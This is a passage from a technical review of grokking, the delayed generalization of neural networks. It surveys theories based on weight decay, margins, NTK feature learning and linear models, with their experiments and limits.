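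Lyu and colleagues experimented on a multiplication table with $d=97$ and entries $ij/d^2$. Every row is a multiple of a single row, so the table has rank 1. They trained on 5% of the entries, or about 470 of 9,409, with $\alpha=10$, a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0001. Gradient descent fitted these entries in about 10 steps, but the test loss fell sharply only after about a million. Filling the unseen entries with 0 gives a mean squared error of about 0.11, which is large for a table whose average entry is 0.24.

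The formula $(\log\alpha)/\lambda$ gives a time of about 23,000, or 230,000 steps at this learning rate. The observed switch came roughly four times later. The formula agrees much better here than in the sparse classification run, where it gave no meaningful time.

A KKT point need not be the solution with the smallest nuclear norm, so the general theorems do not prove that training recovers the matrix. Theorem 3.12 of Lyu and colleagues fills this gap for matrices of bounded rank. It adds a small random perturbation to the starting weights, which keeps training from getting stuck at a saddle point. Given enough observed entries, gradient flow then converges to a global minimizer of the penalized loss, and with high probability the result differs from the true matrix by at most about

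$$\sqrt{\lambda\|X^*\|_*}\;\mu^2\log d.$$

Here $\|X^*\|_*$ is the nuclear norm of the true matrix, and $\mu$ measures how unevenly its content is spread over the rows. The error goes to zero as the weight decay goes to zero. The theorem does not bound the training time, so it does not show that recovery happens near $(\log\alpha)/\lambda$.

The theorem also requires on the order of $\mu^4 d\log^2 d$ observed entries. For the multiplication table, $\mu$ is about 3, which gives about 160,000 entries, ignoring constants, far more than the table contains. The experiment succeeded with about 470, so the theorem explains why recovery is possible in large matrices but greatly overstates how much data this table needed.

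### Drift along the set of solutions

The theorems of Lyu and colleagues require a homogeneous network and starting weights whose scale goes to infinity. Boursier and colleagues assume neither, and consider gradient flow on any sufficiently smooth loss as the weight decay goes to zero and the starting weights stay fixed. Over any fixed stretch of time, the effect of weight decay then vanishes, and the weights approach the point where training without it would end.

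To see what weight decay does later, one has to measure time in units of $1/\lambda$. With $\tau=\lambda t$, the initial fit takes almost no time, and the weights then follow

$$\frac{d\theta}{d\tau}=-P(\theta)\,\theta.$$

Weight decay alone would pull the weights straight towards zero, in the direction $-\theta$. The projection $P(\theta)$ keeps only the component of this pull along the set of solutions, because the loss gradient cancels the rest. The weights therefore move in the direction that shrinks their norm fastest while preserving the fit.

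The projected pull is never longer than $\theta$ itself, so it again takes at least $(\log\alpha)/\lambda$ time to shrink the weights from length $\alpha$ to length 1.

Boursier and colleagues also show that, as the weight decay goes to zero, the final weights approach KKT points of the minimum-norm problem on the set of solutions. If the drift leads to a strict local minimum of the norm, training with weak enough weight decay ends close to that minimum. The corresponding theorem of Lyu and colleagues covers only one moment in a window after the switch.

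This result is more general, but it concerns only optimization. It does not guarantee that the test loss falls during the drift, and it gives no reason to expect a sudden improvement. Xu and colleagues point out that the test loss in regression typically falls smoothly, without the plateau that test accuracy shows in classification.

In their own matrix-completion run, Boursier and colleagues trained on half the entries of a 20×20 matrix of rank 3. They wrote the prediction as $UV^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ have ten columns each, so its rank could be at most 10. With a weight decay of 0.001, the prediction's singular values quickly became large, and the network fitted the training entries by time 1. From about time 100, all but three singular values began to shrink, and by time 10,000 the prediction matched the true matrix.

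They also trained a ReLU network with 100 hidden units on ten points from a curve made of three ReLU functions. It fitted the points by time 1 but predicted badly between them. By time 100,000 the weights were much smaller and the predictions much better. The theory does not cover this network, because ReLU units are not smooth.

*The Geometry of Grokking*, which illustrated the drift with three weights, contains similar theorems for squared error. In these theorems, training starts from a network that already fits its data perfectly. If weight decay is weak enough, the weights stay arbitrarily close to the set of solutions. Near this set, the loss gradient becomes perpendicular to it, so weight decay alone determines how the weights move along it.

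Both analyses assume that the solutions form a smooth surface, without corners or crossings. *The Geometry of Grokking* proves that this holds for almost every choice of training targets, but structured targets can be exceptions, and the rank-3 matrix is one. At its smallest-norm solution, small changes to the weights can move the 200 observed entries in at most $3\times(20+20-3)=111$ independent directions, so the smooth-surface argument fails at the solution that generalizes. Boursier and colleagues exclude such degenerate points from their analysis of matrix completion and leave them as an open problem.

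### Can norm reduction alone create features?

A second result in *The Geometry of Grokking* concerns how the drift changes a network's features. Consider a two-layer network with first-layer weights $W_1$, hidden values $H$ for the training inputs and targets $Y$. Suppose that the output layer always adapts immediately to the hidden layer and fits the targets exactly with the smallest possible weights. Reducing the total norm then means reducing

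$$\|W_1\|^2+\operatorname{tr}\!\left(Y^\top(HH^\top)^{-1}Y\right).$$

The second term is the squared norm of the output layer. It is small when the hidden values make the targets easy to produce, so training changes the first layer's features until small output weights can fit the targets.

The paper simulates these dynamics on addition modulo 37, with 512 hidden ReLU units and 70% of the 703 unordered pairs used for training. The training loss was exactly zero throughout. Test accuracy was no better than guessing for the first 500 steps and reached 100% after about 2,000. Meanwhile, the first-layer weights arranged the numbers on circles, as in networks that learn modular addition by ordinary training. Because there was no training error left to reduce, the features in this simulation come from the pressure to keep both layers small.

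This is strong evidence that norm reduction can produce Fourier features, but the simulation replaces ordinary training with an approximation. In separate runs with ordinary gradient descent, the paper compares each weight update with the direction that reduces the norm fastest along the set of solutions. The two were most closely aligned while generalization was improving.

### The error that weight decay leaves behind

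In actual training, weight decay keeps a network from fitting its targets perfectly. Pracher and colleagues built a theory of grokking on the small error that remains. For a homogeneous network of degree $L$ and a fixed NTK, they proved that the error settles at

$$r_j=-\frac{L\lambda}{\kappa_j+L\lambda}\,y_j.$$

Here $y_j$ is the component of the targets along the $j$-th eigenvector of the NTK, $\kappa_j$ is the corresponding eigenvalue, and $r_j$ is the remaining error. The weight decay $\lambda$ is measured relative to the scale of the loss. In a network of degree 2, 1% of a component remains unlearned if its eigenvalue is $198\lambda$, and half remains unlearned if its eigenvalue is $2\lambda$. The relative error is therefore largest in the directions that the current features represent worst.

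The remaining error is related to the multipliers in the minimum-norm problem. When the weights stop changing, the loss gradient balances weight decay, so $\lambda\theta=-\sum_i r_i\nabla f(\theta;x_i)$, where $r_i$ is now the error on output $i$. This is the KKT equation with multipliers $\mu_i=-r_i/\lambda$. As $\lambda$ goes to zero, the errors vanish, but their ratio to $\lambda$ does not. The drift along the set of solutions and the remaining error therefore both reflect the balance between the loss gradient and weight decay.

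Pracher and colleagues then ask how this error changes the NTK. For modular addition, they follow one Fourier pattern that is part of the targets, with target size $y$, remaining error $r$ and NTK strength $\kappa$. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the strength approximately follows

$$\frac{d\kappa}{dt}=-a\,r-2\lambda\kappa,$$

where $a$ measures how strongly the error feeds back into the NTK. The output falls short of its target, so $r$ is negative and the first term strengthens the pattern, while weight decay weakens it. If the error settles quickly, substituting its value gives

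$$\frac{d\kappa}{dt}=2\lambda\left(\frac{a\,y}{\kappa+2\lambda}-\kappa\right).$$

A pattern absent from the targets has $y=0$ and fades, while one that belongs to the task grows to a positive strength. With learning rate $\eta$, this growth takes a number of steps proportional to $1/(\eta\lambda)$. Test accuracy can still jump, because each prediction changes only when its margin crosses zero, and many test examples may cross at about the same strength.

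### Thousands of networks on a grid

To test the predicted delay, Pracher and colleagues trained networks on addition modulo 23 with every combination of 84 learning rates and 90 weight decays. They repeated the experiment with a small transformer on a 42×45 grid. Each network was trained on 368 pairs using squared error and tested on the other 161. They counted a run as grokking if training and test accuracy both ended above 90%.

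| | ReLU network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | 84 × 90 | 42 × 45 |
| Training runs | 7,560 | 1,890 |
| Learning rates | 0.1 to 100 | 0.005 to 1,000 |
| Weight decays | 0.000005 to 0.002 | 0.0000001 to 0.001 |
| Steps per run | 24,000 | 60,000 |
| Learning rate × weight decay × steps at the edge of grokking | about 2.6 | about 1.0 |

The last row follows from the curves that Pracher and colleagues fitted to the boundary between memorizing and grokking. Over most of the range with weak weight decay, the product of learning rate $\eta$ and weight decay $\lambda$ was nearly constant along this boundary. The time at which test accuracy began to rise was also roughly proportional to $1/(\eta\lambda)$. The transformer followed the same rule, although the theory assumes a homogeneous network and the transformer is not homogeneous.

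Strong weight decay caused a different failure, in which some networks fitted their training data and later lost the fit. In one example, training accuracy peaked at 95% and ended at 20%, much like the collapse Lyu and colleagues saw in their ReLU network.

All runs on a grid used the same random seed and the same training pairs, so the grids test the effect of the two settings thoroughly but provide little evidence of how much the results depend on chance. Instead of sampling pairs at random, Pracher and colleagues chose 16 of the 23 possible differences $a-b$ and trained on all pairs with those differences, which preserves the symmetry that their theory relies on.

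The formula for the remaining error is exact for a homogeneous network with a fixed NTK, but the step from that error to delayed generalization needs several approximations:

- Gradient flow stands in for full-batch gradient descent.
- The chosen Fourier pattern stays close to an eigenvector of the NTK, hardly mixes with other patterns and contains most of the remaining error.
- The feedback $a$ is positive and changes slowly. Homogeneity and symmetry do not guarantee its sign.
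- The error settles much faster than the NTK changes.
- One threshold for the strength $\kappa$ replaces the separate margins of all the test examples.

The grid results cannot test most of these assumptions, because Pracher and colleagues inferred the NTK strengths from the boundary instead of measuring them. In the best fit, the network generalizes at an NTK strength only 0.03% higher than the one at which the slow phase begins, and an extra factor slows the predicted growth about 25-fold. They treat these values as effective parameters that do not show how much the NTK actually grows. The fit is therefore much stronger evidence for the predicted dependence on learning rate and weight decay than for the mechanism.

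The linear model in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* shows the same dependence on $1/(\eta\lambda)$, as Pracher and colleagues acknowledge, so this dependence is not specific to feature learning either.

Pracher and colleagues provide more direct evidence from an intervention on 40 pairs of networks trained on addition modulo 97. Each pair shared starting weights and training data, but for the first 3,000 of 30,000 steps, one network had an added penalty that pulled its NTK towards that of a separately trained network. The penalized network reached 50% test accuracy after 13,500 steps on average, compared with 20,200 for its partner. Better early features therefore shortened the delay, even though the penalty had ended more than 10,000 steps earlier. The penalty changed many Fourier patterns at once, so the experiment does not test the equation for a single pattern. The separately trained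 network had also seen a different half of the addition table, so its NTK may have carried information about sums missing from the other networks' training data.

### A network that generalizes while its norm grows

Networks can generalize late without a small Euclidean norm. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) reports networks that learned modular addition with a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of the weights instead of ordinary weight decay. A weaker penalty delayed generalization, as weaker weight decay does, but the Euclidean norm rose while the network generalized. A reduction in a different norm could still explain this result.

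Kumar and colleagues removed the penalty altogether. They trained a two-layer network by plain gradient descent, without weight decay, to predict $y(x)=\frac12(v\cdot x)^2$, where $v$ is a fixed direction that the network has to discover. The network computes

$$f(x)=\frac bN\sum_{i=1}^N\left(w_i\cdot x+\frac\varepsilon2(w_i\cdot x)^2\right),$$

with $N$ hidden units whose output weights are fixed at 1. The multiplier $b$ controls the size of the output, and $\varepsilon$ controls how much each hidden unit can contribute to a quadratic function. The training loss fell early and the test loss fell much later, while the norm of the weights grew.

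Averages over the hidden units show what happened in between. Write $\bar w$ for the average of the weight vectors and $M$ for the average of the matrices $w_iw_i^\top$, which records how strongly the weights point in each direction. The network's output is then

$$f(x)=b\,\bar w\cdot x+\frac{b\varepsilon}{2}\,x^\top Mx.$$

It equals the target for every input when $\bar w=0$ and $M=vv^\top/(b\varepsilon)$, so the linear part must vanish and all the weights must lie along $v$. At the start, $\bar w$ is near zero, but the weights point equally in all directions.

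With $D$ inputs, the initial NTK gives linear functions a strength of $1/D$ and quadratic functions only order $1/D^2$. The network therefore starts by fitting the training data mostly with a linear function, even though the target has no linear part, and the test loss rises. After about 1,000 to 2,000 passes through the data, the weights turn towards $v$, the linear part shrinks and the test loss falls.

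The formula for $M$ also explains how the norm can grow. A perfect solution has an average squared weight length of $|v|^2/(b\varepsilon)$, which is large when $\varepsilon$ is small. If this exceeds the starting value, the network has to enlarge its weights to generalize.

Kumar and colleagues changed the delay without using the norm as a control:

- A larger output multiplier $b$ kept the network in the kernel regime longer and lengthened the delay. A small one removed the delay.
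- A smaller $\varepsilon$ made the initial features less suitable and also lengthened the delay. The final test loss was nevertheless lower, because the network had to learn better features.
- The delay appeared only with a moderate amount of data. A kernel predictor needs on the order of $D^2$ examples for this task, while a network that learns features can succeed with on the order of $D$. With too few examples the network never generalized, and with very many the training and test losses fell together.

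Reducing the output multiplier also removed grokking on handwritten digits and in a one-layer transformer that learned modular addition with cross-entropy and AdamW. For a two-layer network, multiplying the starting weights by a factor had about the same effect as multiplying the output by the square of that factor.

### What drives the change of features without weight decay

These results conflict with a remark by Boursier and colleagues that, to their knowledge, grokking in regression cannot occur without weight decay. In their theory, training without weight decay stops at the first solution it reaches. The network of Kumar and colleagues had not yet reached a solution when its training loss first became low. Its early, kernel-like fit was imperfect, and the remaining error kept changing the features. Whether such a run counts as grokking depends partly on how low the training loss must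 be before one calls the data fitted.

*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* isolates this effect in a model that one can solve. One input equals the label times a small number $\varepsilon$, and $d$ further inputs are pure noise. The model multiplies the informative input by a product of two weights, $uv$, and each noise input by a single weight. The noise weights adapt quickly and fit most of the $n$ training labels by chance. The contribution of the informative input, $\theta=\varepsilon uv$, then grows slowly according to

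$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}\approx2\varepsilon q\,\theta(1-\theta),$$

where $q$ is the fraction of the squared labels that the noise inputs cannot fit. Without weight decay, $q$ is about $1-d/n$ when there are fewer noise inputs than examples. For $n=400$, $d=360$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, it is about 0.1, which gives a time scale of roughly $1/(\varepsilon q)=1{,}000$. In simulations with these values, the model reached 95% test accuracy without weight decay at about the predicted time. A weight decay of 0.001 prevented it from doing so.

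With more noise inputs than examples, the noise weights can fit every label exactly. The error is then zero, so training no longer strengthens the weight on the informative input, and test accuracy ends at chance. Feature learning after an early fit therefore requires something that keeps changing the weights. In this model and in the polynomial task, the weights keep changing because the early fit is incomplete. In the experiments of Pracher and colleagues, weight decay keeps the error from vanishing, and under cross-entropy the loss never reaches zero.

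The move from the kernel regime to the rich regime can therefore still explain grokking when neither the margin nor the norm can explain it in the usual way. But it predicts less, because a change of features alone does not specify a solution that training should approach, as the margin and norm problems do, and so gives no particular solution to test for generalization. Kumar and colleagues give no formula for the number of examples or the training time that their network needs.

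One experiment showed how much generalization depends on the match between the task and the starting features. It used random inputs and replaced the labels with eigenvectors of the initial NTK, ordered from strongest to weakest. The network generalized immediately when the target was the first eigenvector, late when it was the 70th, and not at all when it was the 100th.

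## Linear models that generalize late without learning features

The gradient of a linear model's output with respect to its weights is the input, so its NTK stays constant throughout training and the model cannot learn new features. Several linear models still fit their training data early and generalize late. In these models, the margin can grow without feature learning, although the margin explanation links the two processes.

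### A classifier with one useful input

Beck, Levi and Bar Sinai (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability*, studied a linear classifier trained on $N$ examples with logistic loss and no weight decay. One input is $+\mu$ for one class and $-\mu$ for the other, so it determines the label. The other $d$ inputs are Gaussian noise. If we multiply each example by its label and rescale, the margin on example $i$ becomes

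$$q_i=b+S\cdot x_i.$$

Here $b$ is the weight on the useful input, $S$ contains the weights on the noise inputs, and each entry of $x_i$ is random with standard deviation $\sigma$, the size of the noise relative to the signal.

On a new example, the noise inputs shift the margin by a random amount with standard deviation $\sigma\|S\|$, so the test accuracy is $\Phi(b/(\sigma\|S\|))$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A classifier generalizes if $b$ is large compared with $\sigma\|S\|$, and memorizes if it relies on noise weights that happen to make $S\cdot x_i$ positive on the training examples.

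Whether noise weights alone can fit every example depends on $d/N$, the ratio of noise inputs to examples. The probability that they can equals the probability of getting fewer than $d$ heads in $N-1$ fair coin tosses. For 400 examples, this is about 2% with 180 noise inputs, 50% with 200 and 98% with 220. As $N$ grows, the probability approaches a jump from 0 to 1 at $d/N=\tfrac12$.

Gradient descent converges to the direction with the largest $L^2$ margin, and below the switch this solution generalizes perfectly. If noise weights alone cannot fit the data, some weighted average of the points $x_i$ is zero, and the same average of the margins is $b$. The smallest margin therefore cannot exceed $b$. For a weight vector of a given length, $b$ is largest when $S=0$, so the max-margin classifier puts no weight on the noise.

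Above the switch, noise weights can raise the smallest margin, and the max-margin classifier uses them. If $M$ is the largest margin that noise weights of length 1 can achieve on their own, the final test accuracy is $\Phi(1/(\sigma M))$. With $\sigma=5$, a standard formula for random points gives an accuracy of about 95% for $d/N=0.52$ and 55% for $d/N=0.8$. In this range, maximizing the margin causes overfitting that longer training does not remove.

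### Why the test loss rises before it falls

With the exponential loss, the weights change at the rates

$$\frac{db}{dt}=e^{-b}\,\frac1N\sum_i e^{-S\cdot x_i},\qquad \frac{dS}{dt}=e^{-b}\,\frac1N\sum_i e^{-S\cdot x_i}x_i.$$

The factor $e^{-b}$ changes the speed of $S$ but not its path, so $S$ follows the path it would take without the useful input. Below the switch, this path ends at a finite vector $S_\infty$, because larger noise weights would sharply increase the loss on some examples. Meanwhile, $b$ keeps growing like $\log t$, so the ratio $b/\|S\|$ grows without bound.

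With strong noise, $S$ moves first. The average exponential loss on new examples is

$$e^{\sigma^2\|S\|^2/2-b}.$$

The test loss rises while the noise weights grow, then falls once they have settled and $b$ keeps growing. The training loss falls throughout because the noise weights fit the training examples.

The delay grows near the switch because $\|S_\infty\|$ grows. When the noise weights can fit nearly all the examples, increasing these weights lowers the loss until the few examples they can't fit dominate it. To reach 95% test accuracy, $b$ must grow to $1.64\,\sigma\|S_\infty\|$. Since $b$ grows only logarithmically with time, this takes time exponential in $\|S_\infty\|$.

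Beck and colleagues also solved a version with one noise input and two training examples, where this input equals 1 and $-(1-2d/N)$. Once $S$ has settled, the test loss takes about 13 times as long as the training loss to reach a given low value at $d/N=0.45$, and about 60,000 times as long at $d/N=0.495$.

In simulations of the full model with 40,000 examples and $\sigma=5$, the delay was long only just below the switch. With plain gradient descent, test accuracy rose from the start, whereas in the original reports of grokking it stayed near chance for a long time. A run with Adam at $d/N=0.495$ did show such a plateau, at 50%.

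The final test accuracy is perfect only because the useful input itself has almost no noise. When Beck and colleagues let this input vary around $\pm0.2$ with a standard deviation of 0.05 or more, test accuracy still rose late but ended below 100%.

In this model, a drift towards a larger normalized margin produces late generalization while the features stay fixed. Beck and colleagues conjecture that grokking in general occurs near critical points of this kind, including in modular arithmetic, where networks must train on a minimum fraction of the operation table to generalize.

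### Linear regression and the threshold for a correct answer

A similar delay occurs under squared error, where no margin keeps growing. In *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023) trained a linear model with $d$ Gaussian inputs on $N$ examples to imitate another linear model.

Gradient descent corrects the weights fastest in directions where the training inputs vary most. Directions with little variation take longest, but they also contribute little to the training loss. In new data all directions vary equally, so the errors that remain count in full. Late in training, when $d<N$, the two losses satisfy

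$$\mathcal L_{\text{test}}\approx\frac{\mathcal L_{\text{train}}}{\left(1-\sqrt{d/N}\right)^2}.$$

At $d/N=0.9$, the test loss is about 380 times the training loss.

To turn this into accuracy, Levi and colleagues counted a prediction as correct if its squared error was below a threshold $\epsilon$, as Liu and colleagues had done in their toy task. Accuracy then reaches about 95% when the loss falls to $\epsilon/4$. For a small threshold and learning rate $\eta$, test accuracy reaches this level later than training accuracy by about

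$$\frac{\log\frac{1}{1-\sqrt{d/N}}}{2\eta\left(1-\sqrt{d/N}\right)^2}$$

steps. With $\eta=0.01$, this is about 40 steps at $d/N=0.1$ and 56,000 at $d/N=0.9$.

The threshold also makes the improvement look sudden. A fall in the loss from $100\epsilon$ to $\epsilon/4$ raises accuracy from 8% to 95%, while the large falls before and after hardly affect it. Levi and colleagues therefore call the late rise in accuracy an artifact of the definition of accuracy. Nothing changes in the model when its loss passes the threshold. However, the lag between the two losses is real and does not depend on the threshold.

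This objection applies most directly to regression tasks that researchers have turned into classification tasks by counting a prediction as correct if its error is within a chosen tolerance. It applies less directly to modular addition, where a prediction is right or wrong without any such tolerance.

The formulas also describe some networks with hidden layers. Levi and colleagues trained a network with 1,000 inputs and 200 hidden tanh units, and its losses closely followed the linear predictions. This suggests that a network can generalize late while staying in the kernel regime. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) also reports late generalization in a linear model and in Gaussian processes, a type of probabilistic kernel model. Adding uninformative inputs lengthened the delay before generalization.

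### A complete proof for ridge regression

When a linear model has more features than training examples, the data do not constrain its weights in some directions. Xu and colleagues' proof for ridge regression, which is linear regression with weight decay, relies on these directions. Their model computes $\langle\theta,\phi(x)\rangle$ from $m$ fixed features, and the targets come from a model of the same form with weights $\theta^*$. They train the model on $n<m$ examples, starting from random weights with variance $\nu^2$.

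We can divide the weights into a part $\theta_\parallel$ in the span of the training feature vectors and a part $\theta_\perp$ perpendicular to all of them. The two parts behave very differently:

- The error in $\theta_\parallel$ shrinks at each step by a factor of at most $1-\eta(s+\lambda)$. Here $s$ measures how strongly the training data constrain the weights in the weakest direction they cover.
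- The perpendicular part shrinks by a factor of exactly $1-\eta\lambda$, because only weight decay acts on it.

The perpendicular part does not affect the training predictions, so the model can fit its data while $\theta_\perp$ is still near its initial size. On new inputs, $\theta_\perp$ adds a random error that lasts until weight decay removes it. If the weights start at zero, $\theta_\perp$ is also zero and there is no such delay.

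The objective is convex, so training reaches its global minimum. This avoids the problem with KKT points that Xu and colleagues raise against earlier proofs. The norm of the weights at the minimum is no larger than that of $\theta^*$, so a standard bound for linear models with small weights guarantees a low test error if there are enough training examples.

For random Gaussian features with variance $1/m$, the training error stays below $\epsilon$ after a time $t_1$, and the test error first falls to $\epsilon$ at a time $t_2$. Xu and colleagues derived the bounds

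$$t_1\le\frac{\log(14m\nu^2/\epsilon)}{2\eta s},\qquad t_2\ge\frac{\log\frac{(m-n)\nu^2}{8m\epsilon}}{2.02\,\eta\lambda}.$$

Their standard experiment used $n=100$, $m=1{,}000$, $\nu^2=1$, $\lambda=0.0001$, $\eta=1$ and $\epsilon=0.01$. The table gives the bounds for this experiment and for variants that each change one setting, with $s$ estimated from random-matrix theory.

| Setting | Steps to fit, at most | Steps to generalize, at least |
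|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1,500 | 12,000 |
| Weight decay 0.00001 | 1,500 | 120,000 |
| Starting variance 10 | 1,800 | 23,400 |
| 50 examples | 590 | 12,200 |
| 2,000 features | 1,200 | 12,200 |

The time to generalize is inversely proportional to the weight decay, which hardly affects the time to fit the training data. Larger initial weights delay both fitting and generalization, but generalization much more. The measured times changed with the settings as the bounds predict. Xu and colleagues found qualitatively similar effects when they trained both layers of a ReLU network to output zero.

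Training on fewer examples lengthens the delay between fitting the training set and generalizing. In ridge regression, this is because the model fits a smaller training set sooner but takes nearly as long to generalize. In Power and colleagues' original experiments on a permutation table, the delay grew because the model generalized later.

The experiment in the table is a better test of delayed generalization than of learning. The features have variance $1/m$ and the target weight vector has length 1, so the average squared target is 0.001, a tenth of the error threshold. A model that always outputs zero would therefore count as having generalized. Late in these runs, the model is mainly losing the random function it had at initialization.

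The theorem also covers targets that are not negligible, but guaranteeing a test error of 0.01 for them would take more than 60 million examples, given the constants in the proof and the feature size used in the experiment.

### Late generalization without weight decay

In ridge regression, weight decay eventually makes the model generalize. In the model from *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, which has one weak input and $d$ noise inputs, weight decay can have the opposite effect. As before, $\theta=\varepsilon uv$ is the weak input's contribution to the output.

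With 400 examples, 360 noise inputs and a starting contribution of $\theta_0=0.1$, the length of the noise weights soon approaches $3(1-\theta)$. By then the formulas give a training accuracy above 99.9% and a test accuracy of about 51%. For 95% test accuracy, $\theta$ has to reach $\delta=0.83$. Without weight decay, this takes a time of about

$$\frac{1}{2\varepsilon(1-d/n)}\log\frac{(1-\theta_0)\,\delta}{\theta_0\,(1-\delta)}.$$

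For $\varepsilon=0.01$ this is 1,900, and starting from $\theta_0=0.01$ raises it to 3,100. The paper proves the formula in the limit of many examples and a weak signal, and its simulations show the predicted logarithmic dependence on the starting value.

A weight decay of 0.0001 lengthens the wait from 1,900 to about 2,500. With weight decay above about 0.00017, the model never reaches 95% test accuracy, because the decay keeps $\theta$ too small.

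Learning the useful input and generalizing are also separate events. With 395 noise inputs instead of 360, the noise weights are larger, so $\theta$ must reach 0.94 before test accuracy reaches 95%, which is predicted to take ten times as long.

This model does not have entirely fixed features, since training the product $uv$ amplifies one input, as in the diagonal network. But the product is not necessary for the delay. If one replaces $uv$ with a single weight, the contribution grows approximately as

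$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=\varepsilon^2\left(1-\frac dn\right)(1-\theta).$$

The model then reaches 95% test accuracy only at about time 170,000. It is an ordinary linear regression without weight decay, and it learns the useful input slowly because that input varies so little.

### Timing as evidence for feature learning

*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) describes grokking as a "norm-driven representational phase transition". In 293 training runs on modular addition, modular multiplication and sparse parity, the grokking delay was inversely proportional to the weight decay and to the learning rate, and it grew with the logarithm of the ratio between the norms before and after the transition.

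Ridge regression produces the same three relationships. The perpendicular weights shrink by a factor of $1-\eta\lambda$ per step, so the time they take to shrink from one length to another is about $1/(\eta\lambda)$ times the logarithm of the ratio of those lengths. The representation cannot change in this model. The 293 runs therefore support the formula for the delay but not the claim that a change of representation causes it.

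Interventions on the weight norm can rule out some linear explanations. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) reports that networks learning modular arithmetic normally generalized at nearly the same norm, within 1 to 2%, as the training fraction varied by a factor of two. Holding the norm above this value delayed generalization but did not prevent it.

In ridge regression, holding the norm high would keep the perpendicular weights from shrinking, so the test error would stay high indefinitely. The ridge mechanism alone therefore cannot explain why these networks generalize late. The mechanism in a linear classifier like that of Beck and colleagues still could, because the ratio $b/\|S\|$ can grow while the total norm stays constant.

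Those who attribute grokking to feature learning can point to evidence besides timing. Mohamadi and colleagues measured large changes in the NTK after networks had fitted the addition table, and Nanda and colleagues found Fourier features that the trained network needs for its answers. Neither can happen in a linear model that receives each number as an arbitrary symbol. The kernel bound of Mohamadi and colleagues also implies that models with fixed features cannot explain how networks reach a low squared loss on modular addition when trained on part of the table, although such models reproduce the delay.

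## Modular addition followed through training: when the features form

The max-margin theorem for modular addition does not determine which path training takes. If test accuracy jumps because the margin has become large, Fourier features should form late. Researchers who tracked networks through training found these features much earlier, often while test accuracy was still close to zero.

### Fourier structure before test accuracy rises

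Nanda and colleagues reported this in 2023 for their transformer trained on addition modulo 113. They introduced progress measures, quantities that change steadily while test accuracy stays flat. Two of them are based on the few frequencies that the finished network uses. The restricted loss is the loss after keeping only these frequencies in the scores, and the excluded loss is the training loss after removing only these frequencies. Removing them raises the training loss only a little when the network has just memorized its training pairs, and much more once the network relies on them.

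After the transformer fitted its training data, its excluded loss rose and its restricted loss fell, while its ordinary training loss barely changed. Nanda and colleagues call this stage circuit formation. Test accuracy jumped only in a later cleanup stage, when weight decay removed the memorized part of the solution. The excluded and restricted losses can be computed only in hindsight, because they depend on the final frequencies.

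Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, measured how much of the algorithm a network contains before it generalizes. Swaroop trained ReLU networks with 256 hidden units on 30% of the pairs modulo 97, and saved the weights when training accuracy first reached 99%. The next step was to find each hidden unit's strongest frequency and its phases, and to build a new network from ideal waves using only these. The rebuilt networks got a substantial share of the unseen pairs right, compared with almost none for the original networks.

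The method also worked on networks that never generalized. When 30% of the training labels were wrong, the final networks had an average accuracy of 0.40% on unseen pairs, but the rebuilt ones reached 95.8%. However, the rebuilding supplies much of the solution. Swaroop also built networks from scratch with random phases that satisfy Gromov's phase condition, and with 256 such units they reached 98.5%. A trained network therefore needs little more than matching frequencies and the right phase relation in most of its hidden units for the rebuilding to work.

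Margin maximization does not easily explain the experiment with wrong labels. A network made only of Fourier features gives the true sum for every pair, so it misclassifies the training pairs with wrong labels and has a negative margin on that training set. It therefore cannot be the max-margin solution, yet Fourier features still formed in the experiment.

Swaroop's input weights were closer to square waves than to the cosines in the max-margin theorem, which assumes squared units. Which shape works better depends on the activation function. In networks built from scratch with 128 ReLU units, square input waves gave 79.7% accuracy and cosines gave 74.8%. With squared units, cosines gave 99.97% and square waves gave 98.6%.

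### How frequencies compete within a hidden unit

He et al. explain why a hidden unit ends up with one frequency. Their proofs cover hidden units with a squared activation, trained by gradient flow on the full addition table with cross-entropy loss, tiny starting weights and no weight decay. While the weights are tiny, the hidden units evolve independently of one another, and so do the frequencies within each unit.

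Suppose that one frequency has amplitude $A$ and phase $\varphi$ in a unit's input weights, and amplitude $B$ and phase $\psi$ in its output weights. For shared input weights, the phase condition is $\psi=2\varphi$. With the mismatch $D=2\varphi-\psi$, the amplitudes approximately follow

$$\frac{dA}{dt}=2pAB\cos D,\qquad \frac{dB}{dt}=pA^2\cos D,$$

and the phases follow

$$\frac{d\varphi}{dt}=-2pB\sin D,\qquad \frac{d\psi}{dt}=p\,\frac{A^2}{B}\sin D.$$

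The phases turn until the mismatch disappears. A smaller mismatch makes the amplitudes grow faster, and larger amplitudes speed up both the growth and the alignment, so a small early advantage becomes a large one. Suppose two frequencies start with the same amplitudes, one with no mismatch and the other with a mismatch of 60 degrees. Solving the equations shows that when the first has grown a hundredfold, the second has grown only about ninefold.

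He and colleagues call this a lottery ticket mechanism because the random starting weights determine which frequency comes to dominate each unit. They proved that if all frequencies in a unit start with equal amplitudes, the one with the smallest mismatch dominates with high probability. In their simulations, a larger starting amplitude also helped a frequency dominate.

The proof has a direct link to margins. While all scores $f_c(a,b)$ are small, the average cross-entropy loss is approximately

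$$\log p-\frac1{p^2}\sum_{a,b}\Big(f_{a+b}(a,b)-\frac1p\sum_c f_c(a,b)\Big).$$

The bracket is the correct answer's score minus the average score over all answers. Up to a constant factor, the sum is the average class-weighted margin from the proof of the max-margin theorem. Early training therefore increases the same quantity that single frequencies maximize in that theorem. But it does so before the network fits its data, without weight decay, and without giving extra weight to the examples with the smallest margins. The theorem's objective helps explain the features, which form without the late drift towards a maximum margin.

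These results do not cover the large starting weights that researchers often use to produce grokking. Squared units also cause trouble in practice because a few well-aligned ones outgrow the others and dominate the output.

He and colleagues found that a ReLU unit mostly keeps its frequency $k$, but that its input weights also pick up smaller waves at $3k$, $5k$ and higher odd multiples. A square wave consists of exactly these frequencies, so the square waves in Swaroop's networks may begin this way.

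### Three stages of training on part of the table

He and colleagues also trained a ReLU network on 75% of the pairs modulo 23, using AdamW with a weight decay of 2. They measured the training run but did not prove anything about the delay.

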